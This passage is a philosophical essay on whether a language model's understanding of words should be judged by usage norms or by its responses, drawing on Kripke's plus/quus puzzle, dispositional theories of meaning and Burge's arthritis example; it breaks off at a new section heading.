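# Should a Language Model's Grasp of Concepts Be Judged by Norms or by Its Responses?

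## What it means to judge a model's understanding of a word

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such programs. People who test these models often want to know whether a model understands the words in its answers, as well as whether the answers are right. They disagree about how to judge this understanding. Some judge by the norms for using a word, meaning how speakers ought to apply it, whatever anyone tends to say. Others judge by the model's responses, looking at what it answers, how consistently it answers, and how closely its answers match people's.

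Suppose someone asks a model what a haiku is. It replies that a haiku is a three-line poem with five syllables in the first line, seven in the second and five in the third. (Poets writing in English often ignore the count, but take it as the rule.) The same person then shows the model this poem and asks whether it is a haiku:

> Rain on the tin roof
> the old dog lifts her head and waits
> then goes back to sleep

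Suppose a model defines a haiku as a poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, then answers yes when asked whether a poem with an eight-syllable middle line is a haiku. By its own definition, it should have answered no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which uses the haiku as a stock example, found mismatches between definition and use in all seven models tested.

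If a person gave the correct definition, it would settle most of our doubts because, as Mancoridis and colleagues explain, people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that haikus run 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, and will presumably give the wrong count when asked for a definition. A person who gives the right count probably doesn't have that misconception, so we would attribute the mistake in the dog poem to careless counting. A model's mistakes may not fall into the same few patterns, so it is less clear how much we can infer from its definition.

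By the normative standard, the model misapplied the word, and would have done so even if everyone in the room had agreed with it. The result of a response-based test depends on what the tester records. Comparing the model's yes with its own definition will reveal an inconsistency, but comparing it with the answers of a hundred people may reveal no error, because most people who glance at three short lines about rain will not count syllables. The model's answer would then match the majority's and be marked correct, while a model that counted properly and answered no would be marked wrong.

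### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers train a chatbot in two stages, as described in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). In the first stage, a network of adjustable numerical weights learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, often trillions of words long. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to improve it. In the second stage, developers train the network on sample conversations, and then on answers that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour replies that people find helpful, honest and harmless.

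Text can usually continue in more than one way. After "To be or not to" the next word is almost certainly "be", but after "This poem is a" it could be "haiku", "sonnet" or "mess". The network therefore learns to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. It can pick the most probable token every time, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3 when asked about the dog poem, it will always answer yes on the first setting, but on the second it will answer no about three times in ten. Anyone who reports what a model "says" has chosen one of these settings, and neither shows the model's real response better than the other.

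The probabilities also shift with the prompt, the text the user supplies. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes-or-no question about the people at the two ends of the line. They then rephrased some of the statements ("Bob is behind Amy"), shuffled the list and asked again. These changes don't affect the correct answer, but with 1,024 names in the line, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got one version right and the other wrong in about a third of the pairs. When "in front of" and "behind" were replaced with "left" and "right", its accuracy on the first version of each list, pooled over all line lengths, fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of these questions, although the correct answers were evenly split between yes and no, so some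 of its answers reflected a bias towards "yes" rather than a judgement about who stood where.

A model's response can also be measured in more than one way. *XCOMPS* (2025), a set of tests of conceptual knowledge in many languages, distinguishes between asking the model outright, comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, and examining the activity inside the network. These methods can give conflicting results. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment by Hu and Frank that used pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better English, and separately checked which sentence the models gave a higher probability. The probabilities often favoured the grammatical sentence more reliably than the explicit answers did, so judging by the answers alone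 would have underrated the models' grasp of grammar. Millière and Buckner point out that finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it, so *XCOMPS* goes too far in treating internal activity as a direct measure of competence.

### The basic terms

A concept is what a thinker uses to classify things and draw inferences, and what a word expresses. Someone with the concept of a cat can tell cats from other animals and, on hearing that there is a cat in the garden, can infer that there is an animal there. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) lists mental representations, abilities and abstract objects as the main candidates. The definition above is meant to suit all three.

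The content of a word or an inner state is what it is about, which determines whether its use is correct. "Milk" on a shopping list is about milk, so coming home with cream is a mistake. A theory of content has to allow for mistakes, and Millière and Buckner show how easily a theory can fail to do so. Flies trigger a certain state in a frog's nervous system, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be mistaken.

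A correctness condition is what must be true for a word to be applied correctly. The condition for calling a leaf "green" is that the leaf is green at the time.

A disposition is what a speaker or model would do in given circumstances, including any mistakes they would make. For example, a man may be disposed to mistakenly call his navy socks black in dim light. Similarly, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 is disposed to answer "yes" about 70% of the time when its answers are sampled at random from its probabilities.

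Conceptual competence is the ability to use a concept correctly across a sufficient range of cases. Someone competent with "cousin" can pick out the cousins at a family wedding and work out that first cousins share a pair of grandparents. Reciting the dictionary entry is not enough to show competence, and one mistake about a second cousin is only weak evidence against it. There is no single answer to how wide the range must be. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, observes that understanding comes in degrees and that we measure it against a comparison class, so a child can understand something well for a four-year-old but poorly for a high school student.

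A performance error is a mistake caused by something other than a lack of competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but misspoke. An English speaker who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks competence in the language.

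The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965) held that linguistic theory is concerned with an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction or error. Competence is what this speaker knows, and performance is what actual speakers do with the language. Because it is disputed whether a model knows anything, Millière and Rathkopf define the two terms without referring to knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some normative standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. On this definition, testers must decide what counts as success before they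 can measure either, so even a tester who means only to record answers starts from some norm.

Models have their own sources of performance error. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which makes the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Miscounting the syllables in a haiku may have a similar cause. The required answer format can also cause errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that has gone through only the first stage of training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

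Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance carries over to language models. People have trouble with sentences that nest one clause inside another, and linguists usually attribute this to working memory, because the trouble grows with each level of nesting. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, and so sees no meaningful gap between their competence and their performance. That may be right about nested clauses, but on other tasks more computation changes the answers a great deal. In the experiment with people in a line, Jiang and Zhai found that, for lines of up to 1,024 names, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly when it had to reply at once and 99.9% when it could first write out long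 reasoning. It would be odd to say that the model acquired the concept of being in front of someone by writing out its reasoning. Yet in a separate set with 2,048 names, the same model with the same allowance for reasoning scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the rewritten one, and it is unclear how to interpret the errors that remained.

### Three separate questions

A dispute about whether the model understands "haiku" can be about what the word means when the model uses it, whether the model applied it correctly, or how good the evidence is. People often switch between these questions without noticing.

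Something must make the word "haiku" in a model's output be about haikus, rather than about short poems that mention the weather, or about nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares this with the study of table manners. An anthropologist can describe which acts count as rude in a community, and can also ask what it is about the community that makes those its manners. Similarly, we can ask what gives a word its meaning. On the normative answer, "haiku" means what it does because certain rules for its use are in force among those who use it. On the response-based answer, the speaker's dispositions to apply the word determine what it means.

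Almost everyone agrees that if "haiku" means haiku, it applies correctly to haikus and to nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) uses the word "green" to explain the disagreement over whether this correctness condition also creates rules for speakers. Normativists hold that it does, and that a speaker who means green by "green" ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Taken literally, this demands too much, since nobody can call every green thing green. Some normativists therefore say only that the speaker *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. Their critics accept the correctness condition but deny that any "ought" or "may" follows from it. For them, a correct application is just a true one, so a person who calls a red door green says something false but breaks no rule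 of meaning.

The response-based answer replaces correctness with responses, which these critics do not do. It takes the correct application of a word to be the one the speaker would make in favourable conditions, or the one most people would make. On the majority version, the dog poem is a haiku if enough people call it one. One can also be a normativist about correctness but not about content, by holding that obligations follow from what a word means but not that they gave it that meaning.

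The normative and response-based standards differ on what counts as evidence that a model is competent with a word. Under the normative standard, the evidence must bear on whether the model applies the word as it ought to across a sufficient range of cases. A test score is therefore only as good as the answer key, meaning the answers the test counts as correct and whatever justifies them. Under the response-based standard, the recorded answers are enough, and competence is whatever we infer from their accuracy, consistency or likeness to human answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Harding and Sharadin's complaint that evaluations of models frequently blur performance and competence, so that a good score is taken as proof of a capacity and a bad one as proof of its absence. Jiang and Zhai more strictly require correct answers throughout a whole family of problems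 governed by one rule, and they accept that a finite test can therefore expose a failure but never certify competence.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A doctor treats a high thermometer reading as evidence of an infection, not as the infection itself. Similarly, someone can hold that norms determine what "haiku" means and which poems it applies to, and still test a model's competence by recording its answers. Stokhof takes roughly this view of understanding in general: to understand is to be able to do something in the right way, which involves a norm, and we ascribe understanding on the basis of many kinds of behaviour, verbal and otherwise. Conversely, someone who thinks that meaning consists only of dispositions can still distrust a test of a hundred poems, because a hundred answers to one wording of the question are a poor sample of what the model is disposed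 to do.

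## Plus and quus: can dispositions settle what a word means?

If a speaker's dispositions determine what a word means, then "plus" means addition for anyone disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued against this view in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and much of the later debate about meaning and norms responds to that book. Kripke was interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of some of the wording.

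### A rule that fits every past answer

Suppose you have done many sums in your life, all with numbers below 57. (Kripke picks a low limit for convenience, but everyone has some limit, since a life is finite and the numbers are not.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a function called quus:

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
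>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Your past answers fit both plus and quus, because every number you have added so far was below 57. For 12 + 10, for example, both rules give 22. They first disagree on 68 + 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5 because 68 is not less than 57.

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but questions whether you were using "plus" to talk about sums. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, quotes Kripke's distinction between two ways in which your answer can be correct. It is correct in the arithmetical sense if 125 is the sum, and in what Kripke calls the metalinguistic sense if your own past meaning of "plus" requires the answer 125.

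Kripke allows you to know every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, so the sceptic's challenge doesn't depend on your having a bad memory. You have to find a fact that made your word mean plus rather than quus, and that also shows why you should answer 125. If you can't, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that this conclusion would also apply to the present, since today's use of "plus" will be past use tomorrow.

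The sceptic can reinterpret any general method you say you learned for adding. Suppose you add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. You have only counted small heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 marbles or more. Any further rule you offer to explain "count" will also contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret. A chatbot that recites the method for adding in columns is in the same position, because we can ask what the words in its recital mean.

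### Three problems for dispositions

A natural reply is that your past includes your dispositions as well as the answers you gave. If someone had asked you yesterday for 68 + 57, you would have said 125. You had that disposition even if nobody asked, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, so perhaps the disposition made your word mean plus. Kripke raises three problems for this reply.

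The finitude problem is that your dispositions cover only a limited range of sums. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give any answer to sums that involve them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Every answer you are disposed to give then fits both functions, so your dispositions, like your past answers, don't settle which one you meant.

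The error problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means the function that matches his answers. Kripke calls this function skaddition, and it works like addition without the carrying. Since 28 is the right answer for skaddition, Smith has made no mistake on the dispositional view.

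| Question | Plus | Quus | Skaddition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 38 | 28 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 115 |

(In the last row, Smith drops the carried 1 and then writes out the final column, 6 + 5 = 11, in full.)

The normativity problem is that a disposition is a fact about what you will say, but the meaning of "plus" is supposed to bear on what you should say. In Kripke's words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." As Jackman puts it, the sceptic asked whether you should have answered 125, and being told that you would have doesn't address that question. Kripke thought almost every objection to the dispositional view comes down to this one.

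### What changes when the speaker is a trained network

Nobody can say exactly how Smith would answer every sum at every hour of the day, but the fixed weights of a trained network determine a probability for every possible next token after every input it can take. A network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that accepts inputs of up to 1,000 tokens can receive about 10<sup>5000</sup> different inputs. That is far too many to list, but we can run the network on any of them and read off all the probabilities, as often as we like.

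A dispositionalist could hardly have better data, and some AI researchers define meaning in roughly dispositionalist terms. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) define it as the connection between symbols and the behaviour they elicit. But they also describe a symbol as the rendering of a social norm, so their definition is not purely about behaviour.

Precise dispositions don't solve the finitude problem. If anything, they make it easier to state, because the network has an exact limit, and a sum whose digits fill more than 1,000 tokens doesn't fit. We can define a function that equals plus whenever the question fits and equals 5 otherwise. A complete table of the network's dispositions, with all 10<sup>5000</sup> rows, would match this function as well as it matched addition.

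The problem of error also arises for the network. Suppose that after "19 + 19 =" the network gives "28" a probability of 0.6 and "38" a probability of 0.4. Those probabilities don't determine which answer is the mistake. If the software always picks the most probable token, the network answers as Smith does. If it samples from these probabilities, the network's answers don't follow any single function.

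A pocket calculator that shows 28 for 19 + 19 is faulty because its manufacturer meant it to add. Kripke points out in his book that machines can break down, and that to say when one has, we need to know the designer's intention as well as the machine's output. The developers of a language model, however, typically write no instructions for addition. In the first stage of training they reward the network for predicting text, and some text is wrong. Suppose the input is a page of a careless pupil's homework with the lines "17 + 15 = 22" and "28 + 14 = 32". The best prediction after "19 + 19 =" is then probably 28, and a network that outputs it is doing what that stage of training shaped it to do. In the second stage, people rank the network's replies, and training favours true answers only as far as those people notice the false ones.

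So the exactness of a network's dispositions helps us find out what it will output, but not which outputs are errors. It allows controlled tests of whether a model extends a rule to new inputs, and Kripke's case inspired some of these tests in 2026.

### Answers under ideal conditions

Dispositionalists usually respond by setting some dispositions aside. Smith forgets to carry because he is careless, and you can't add enormous numbers because your life is short. Perhaps "plus" means whatever function you would compute under ideal conditions, with enough time, memory and attention.

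Kripke asks us to describe those conditions. If we say that you are given extra brain matter and a longer life, we have no idea what you would answer. You might go mad, or start answering by a quus-like rule. If we say instead that you gain the means to carry out your intentions about "plus", then you would certainly give the sum, but only because we have assumed that you intended addition. The dispositions were supposed to establish that, so the account is circular.

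The philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks that Kripke asks too much of dispositions, because even ordinary ones can cover cases that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. The philosopher Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would arrive with the same structure it has here. But to answer questions about extremely large numbers, you might need a brain the size of the universe. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, which doesn't show that you have the potential to be a world champion.

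Jared Warren has a more promising way to reach the large numbers, which *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster* (Guardo 2021) sets out in detail. You can't finish a sum with a million columns, but for each column you are disposed to add the two digits and any carried 1 correctly. Together, these dispositions determine the right total without a bigger brain. The same idea would work for a network if a simple program fed it one column at a time. But suppose the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.999 in each column, independently of the others. If the software always picks the most probable digit, it will get a 1,000-column total right every time, but if it draws digits at random according to the network's probabilities, its chance of getting the total right is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. So whether the network's dispositions amount to addition depends on how we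 set the software to pick digits.

To account for mistakes, Warren appeals to normal conditions, in which nothing such as drunkenness or exhaustion interferes with the speaker's thinking. The answer that counts is the one the speaker gives in the overwhelming majority of such situations and keeps giving after checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rule-following objects that these conditions leave open two possibilities. A sober, rested speaker who answers 125 may mean plus and be right, or may mean some quus-like function and be consistently wrong. A condition that excluded the second possibility would have to mention what the speaker means, which would make the account circular again.

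Guardo also has an objection that would apply even if Warren had found dispositions that matched addition perfectly. Smith has some dispositions for when he is rested and others for when he is tired. Both are facts about him, so a dispositionalist must explain why the rested ones determine what he means. Answering that they give the correct answers assumes that "plus" means addition. Scientists who identify our stored general knowledge with states of the neocortex must give a similar explanation, and they offer evidence from brain injuries and scans.

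Guardo also shows how hard it is to specify ideal conditions under which a speaker's dispositions would settle what a word means. One option is to improve the speaker's brain, but then we are no longer describing the actual speaker. A diamond cup would break easily if someone rebuilt it as glass, but that doesn't make it fragile. The other option is to leave the brain alone and supply unlimited paper, pencils and time. That does describe the actual speaker, but someone with an incurable habit of dropping carries will keep dropping them even with those supplies.

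Both options have counterparts in model testing. Retraining a network changes its weights, so its later answers are poor evidence of what it meant before. Letting it write out its reasoning doesn't change the weights, and in Jiang and Zhai's experiment with people in a line this raised the scores considerably. But testers usually prefer written reasoning because it produces more right answers. That is a sensible reason if they already have an answer key, but they can't then use the answers the model gives with written reasoning to show that the key is right.

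### Horwich's law of use

Paul Horwich, who has developed the best-known theory of meaning as use, looks for the basic fact about a word that explains the rest of its use, rather than trying to match its meaning to a list of answers. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) describes this fact as a regularity in which sentences containing the word speakers accept in which circumstances. Horwich tries to state the regularity without using "means", "true" or "ought". It is an idealised law, and speakers depart from it when other factors interfere, much as real gases depart slightly from the ideal gas law. Smith's dropped carries could be such departures.

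Horwich also rejects Kripke's assumption that if use determines meaning, we must be able to work out from the use of "plus" exactly which answers are correct. He thinks that once a word means dog, it follows trivially that the word is true of dogs and of nothing else, so the facts about use only have to explain how the word came to have that meaning. In *A Straight Solution to Kripke's Sceptical Paradox*, he concludes that there are genuine empirical facts of meaning.

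It is hard to say which law is the ideal one, because we can describe Smith as following the law for addition with some interference, or the law for skaddition with none. Horwich would choose the law that best explains everything Smith does with the word, which gives us more evidence than his answers to sums alone. If Smith accepts that 19 + 19 must be two less than 20 + 20, and is embarrassed when a teacher shows him the missing 1, then addition explains more of his behaviour. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* denies that the dispositions Horwich picks out can explain how we use words at all. Even if we agree on the law, we still need a principle that takes us from it to addition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity notes that the sceptic can propose another principle that takes us from the same law to quus.

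Horwich's theory sets a standard that chatbots can meet more easily than most. Janović and Babič point out that, for Horwich, a speaker's use of a word only has to come close enough to the community's basic use of it to be correct, and no particular inner state of understanding is required. A model that adds correctly, explains carrying, spots other people's mistakes and applies sums to shopping bills would seem to qualify, at least for "plus". But on this theory the tester has to explain all of this behaviour together, and can't rely on a score on one kind of question. Finding the circuit in the network that does the adding may help with the explanation, though circuits, too, have a finite range and can misfire.

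### A sense of what fits

Hannah Ginsborg adds a sense of appropriateness to the dispositional account. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) argues that you mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 + 57 and, in saying it, you take 125 to be the appropriate answer given how you have used "plus" before. Ginsborg calls this sense primitive because it doesn't depend on first grasping a rule. A child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 may feel that 10 belongs there without being able to say "add two", whereas a parrot trained to tap out the same numbers has the disposition but no such feeling.

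In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) uses the example of a pupil who has been writing the even numbers and follows 1000 with 1004. Ginsborg thinks the pupil's mistake is more basic than breaking the rule "add two", because the ability to go on with a series is what lets us grasp rules. If so, the sceptic's strategy of reinterpreting each new rule no longer works, since the speaker isn't relying on a rule that needs interpreting.

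This gives the speaker a notion of "should" that a bare disposition lacks, but it doesn't obviously solve the error problem. Smith considers 28 just as appropriate as you consider 38, so his sense of what is appropriate can't make him wrong. Ginsborg's account also doesn't reduce appropriateness to anything else. Guardo suggests that it may therefore escape his objection, since it no longer explains meaning in terms of dispositions alone.

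This attitude is hard to test for in a language model. A probability of 0.99 for "125" is just a strong disposition. If we ask the model whether 125 was the right thing to say and it outputs "yes", we have only recorded another response. We credit children with a sense of what fits partly because they hesitate, correct themselves and protest when someone else continues the series wrongly. Chatbots can produce text that does all of this, but they learned from a vast amount of writing in which people do the same, so their text is weaker evidence of the attitude.

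### Kripke's appeal to the community

Kripke's own answer, again on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that no fact about you makes "plus" mean addition. He asks instead when we are entitled to say that someone means addition, and why saying so is useful. Roughly, we are entitled to say it of Jones if his answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and his mistakes are not often bizarre. Saying so is useful because we rely on one another. For example, if you hand a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", you need someone who counts as you do.

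A person considered alone has nothing to compare his answers with. If Robinson Crusoe has lived alone on an island since birth, any use of a word that seems right to him is right. In a community, other people can say that he is wrong.

We could treat a chatbot as we treat Jones, and in practice many people do. Kripke's condition would also give us a reason to distinguish between its errors. An answer of 28 to 19 + 19 looks like a common slip in addition, but an answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would make us doubt that the model was adding at all.

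Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit both plus and a function that differs from it for numbers too large for anyone to add. He adds that if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then whatever seems right to the community is also right, so appealing to the community doesn't solve the problem. This second objection isn't fatal to Kripke, because he doesn't define the correct answer as the one most people give. He gives conditions under which we may say that Jones means addition, and these wouldn't make 28 the sum of 19 and 19 even if everyone in a town forgot to carry.

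A more serious difficulty is that Kripke's condition is itself a rule for using sentences such as "Jones means addition". Boghossian and others have argued that if there are no facts about what any rule requires, there are none about what this one requires. Some philosophers, Boghossian among them, conclude that facts about what we mean or think can't be reduced to anything simpler. Kripke called this move desperate because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many cases. This view would also give a tester nothing new to measure.

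### Does meaning supply an "ought"?

Kripke's normativity problem assumes that if you mean addition by "plus", you ought to answer with the sum. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss are among the critics who accept that words have correctness conditions but deny that any "ought" follows from them. They think calling a use of a word "correct" only classifies it, as a botanist classifies a leaf as oak or not oak.

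They argue that we get an "ought" only by adding something from outside the meaning. If you want to stay dry, the weather affects what you ought to wear, but nobody concludes that the weather is normative. Likewise, if you want to tell the truth about 68 + 57, you ought to say 125. If neither you nor your listener cares about the truth, Hattiangadi thinks no obligation remains. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normative view, replies that a speaker who gives a different answer has still violated an obligation, though not a serious one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity points out that not every conditional "must" is like the one about the weather. If you want to castle in chess, you must move your king and a rook in a certain way, because that is what castling is. Claudine Verheggen similarly argues that meaning differs from the weather, since what a word means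 always determines something about how to use it when you intend to say something meaningful. The entry replies that a speaker may not care about using words correctly, just as someone may not care about getting wet.

The question is difficult, and Boghossian has changed his mind about it. In 1989 he thought the meaning of "green" directly implied normative truths about how to use the word. By 2005, as Ginsborg recounts, he saw nothing obviously normative about a truth condition. Elsewhere he observes that the critics count a notion as normative only if it directly implies claims about what someone ought to do, and he asks how much the label "normative" matters to explaining meaning in naturalistic terms.

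Ginsborg thinks both sides have misread Kripke. On her reading, his "ought" is about going on in the way your earlier use of the word requires, not about telling the truth, so the past tense in the sceptic's question is essential. This seems right as a reading of Kripke, but his own claim is conditional. He says you should answer 125 if you intend to accord with what you meant before, so a critic can say that the intention supplies the "should" here as well.

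The anti-normativists seem to me to have the stronger argument, at least about "plus". But even if they are right, the dispositional view still faces the finitude and error problems, because neither depends on claims about what speakers ought to say. A theory that makes 28 the correct answer for Smith is wrong even if meaning imposes no obligations on anyone.

### What this leaves for evaluation

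Even if the anti-normativists are right, a tester can still mark 28 as the wrong answer to 19 + 19, because an answer key requires only correctness conditions. What the model ought to answer then depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants a model to run its payroll needs it to answer 38, while a publisher that wants examples of typical pupils' mistakes may need it to answer 28, even though 28 is not the sum. Defenders of the normative standard would have to give up only the idea that the model, simply by meaning something by "plus", comes under an obligation that it can break.

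The tester doesn't have to know what the model means, either. The tester asked the question, so the tester's "+" determines which answer is correct in Kripke's arithmetical sense. A sceptic can ask what made the tester's "+" mean addition, but Kripke's sceptic has to take present meanings for granted to state the problem. A tester who only counts how often two answers match also takes the meaning of "match" for granted.

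Showing that the model has the concept of addition and merely slipped takes more. That claim is about the model's own use of "plus", and a list of its answers can't establish it, because the same list fits a model that skadds without error. A tester can reasonably consider which explanation is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis thought that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, since someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big. Critics reply that you know what you mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest account of your past answers. That may be a good objection to Lewis's theory of meaning, but a tester, unlike the speaker, has to infer what "plus" means.

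The tester can also get better evidence by asking Smith to check his answer with marbles, counting out two heaps of 19 and pushing them together. If he counts 38, crosses out the 28 and starts carrying in later sums, he was probably adding badly. If he counts 38 but insists that "19 plus 19" is still 28, skaddition becomes the better explanation.

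## The arthritis patient: having a concept while misusing its word

To decide whether Smith was adding badly or skadding well, we looked only at his sums, his marbles, and his reaction when the heaps came to 38. Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that looking at one person is sometimes not enough, because what he means by a word, and even what he thinks when he uses it, can depend on how the people around him use it. Philosophers call this view social externalism.

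### One inner life in two communities

Burge's example is a man who has had arthritis for years and knows, among other things, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom. He would rather have it than liver cancer. He tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a definition the man could have found in any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

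Burge then has us imagine the same life in a different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, everything that happens to the man's body is the same. He has the same aches, he hears and says the same words at the same times, and he is just as ready to agree that arthritis can occur in the thigh. The only difference is that doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople in this community use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including some outside the joints. Philosophers often call this wider group "tharthritis".

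In the last step, Burge interprets the second story. "Arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, and the man has never learned another word that does. Burge concludes that the man has no thoughts about arthritis. The man fears that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and this fear may well be correct.

| | Our community | The imagined community |
|---|---|---|
| What the man says | "I have arthritis in my thigh" | "I have arthritis in my thigh" |
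| His body, experiences and dispositions | The same | The same |
| What doctors call "arthritis" | Inflammation of the joints only | That and other rheumatoid ailments |
| What he believes | That he has arthritis in his thigh (false) | That he has tharthritis in his thigh (possibly true) |

The man's thoughts would differ between the two communities even if the doctor never corrected him. Burge remarks that the man could have dropped dead as soon as he had voiced his fear, and the difference would have remained.

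### Wrong by a standard he had never heard of

If dispositions determine meaning, the patient's word "arthritis" covers some pains in the thigh, because he is disposed to apply it to them. In that case he said something true in a slightly unusual dialect, and the doctor had no grounds to correct him. On Burge's reading, he said something false about arthritis, and the community's rule for the word made it false even though he had never come across that rule. On this reading, communal norms can fix a word's content even when the speaker's responses conflict with them.

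A dispositionalist could reply that we have left out the man's most important disposition, which is to defer to doctors when they correct him. Perhaps his word means whatever he would apply it to after asking an expert. But he has that disposition in both communities. In ours it leads him to drop the belief about his thigh, and in the other he would keep it, because the doctors there would agree with him. So his readiness to defer helps to settle what he means only in combination with how the doctors in his community use the word.

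The same reasoning applies to Smith. If he learned "plus" at school with the rest of us and treats his teachers as authorities on it, he means addition and is bad at it, however well skaddition fits his answers. Kripke appealed to the community to specify when we may say this about Smith, whereas Burge takes the community's practice to be part of what makes it true. But Burge assumes that the community's words already have settled meanings, so a sceptic can still ask what settled them.

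Burge's argument isn't a proof, because its last step is open to other interpretations, as Sawyer (2003) stresses in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*. An individualist, who holds that facts about a person alone fix that person's thoughts, can say that in both communities the man has a private notion that covers thighs. But then his wife misreports his belief when she says "He thinks he's got arthritis in his thigh". Most of us are slightly wrong about exactly what most words cover, so we would have to reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say about one another's beliefs.

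Sawyer describes a less drastic reply from Åsa Wikforss, one of the anti-normativists in the debate about Kripke. Wikforss suggests that the man may not have misunderstood the word. The two communities might share one concept but have different theories of the disease, and the imagined community could even be ours in the future, after research shows that arthritis also affects the ligaments. Sawyer answers that Burge is entitled to stipulate that, in his story, the word applies only to joints. That seems fair, though with a real disease it can be hard to tell which parts of a doctor's account are definition and which are theory.

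Burge later gave an example that doesn't rely on misunderstanding. A man uses "sofa" as everyone does and knows what everyone says about sofas, but he comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, and that people are wrong to think they are for sitting on. He proposes sensible tests of this. In a second community, the things that look like sofas are religious objects and would collapse under a person's weight. There the same doubts are correct, but they are about a different kind of object, which Sawyer calls "safos".

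Sawyer uses the two examples to distinguish partly grasping a concept from having a false theory about the things it applies to. Someone who also calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" has only a partial grasp of the concept, because he can't reliably tell sofas from other things. The man with the religious theory picks out sofas perfectly, so he grasps the concept fully even though his theory about sofas is false.

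### Competent speakers who reject "every vixen is a vixen"

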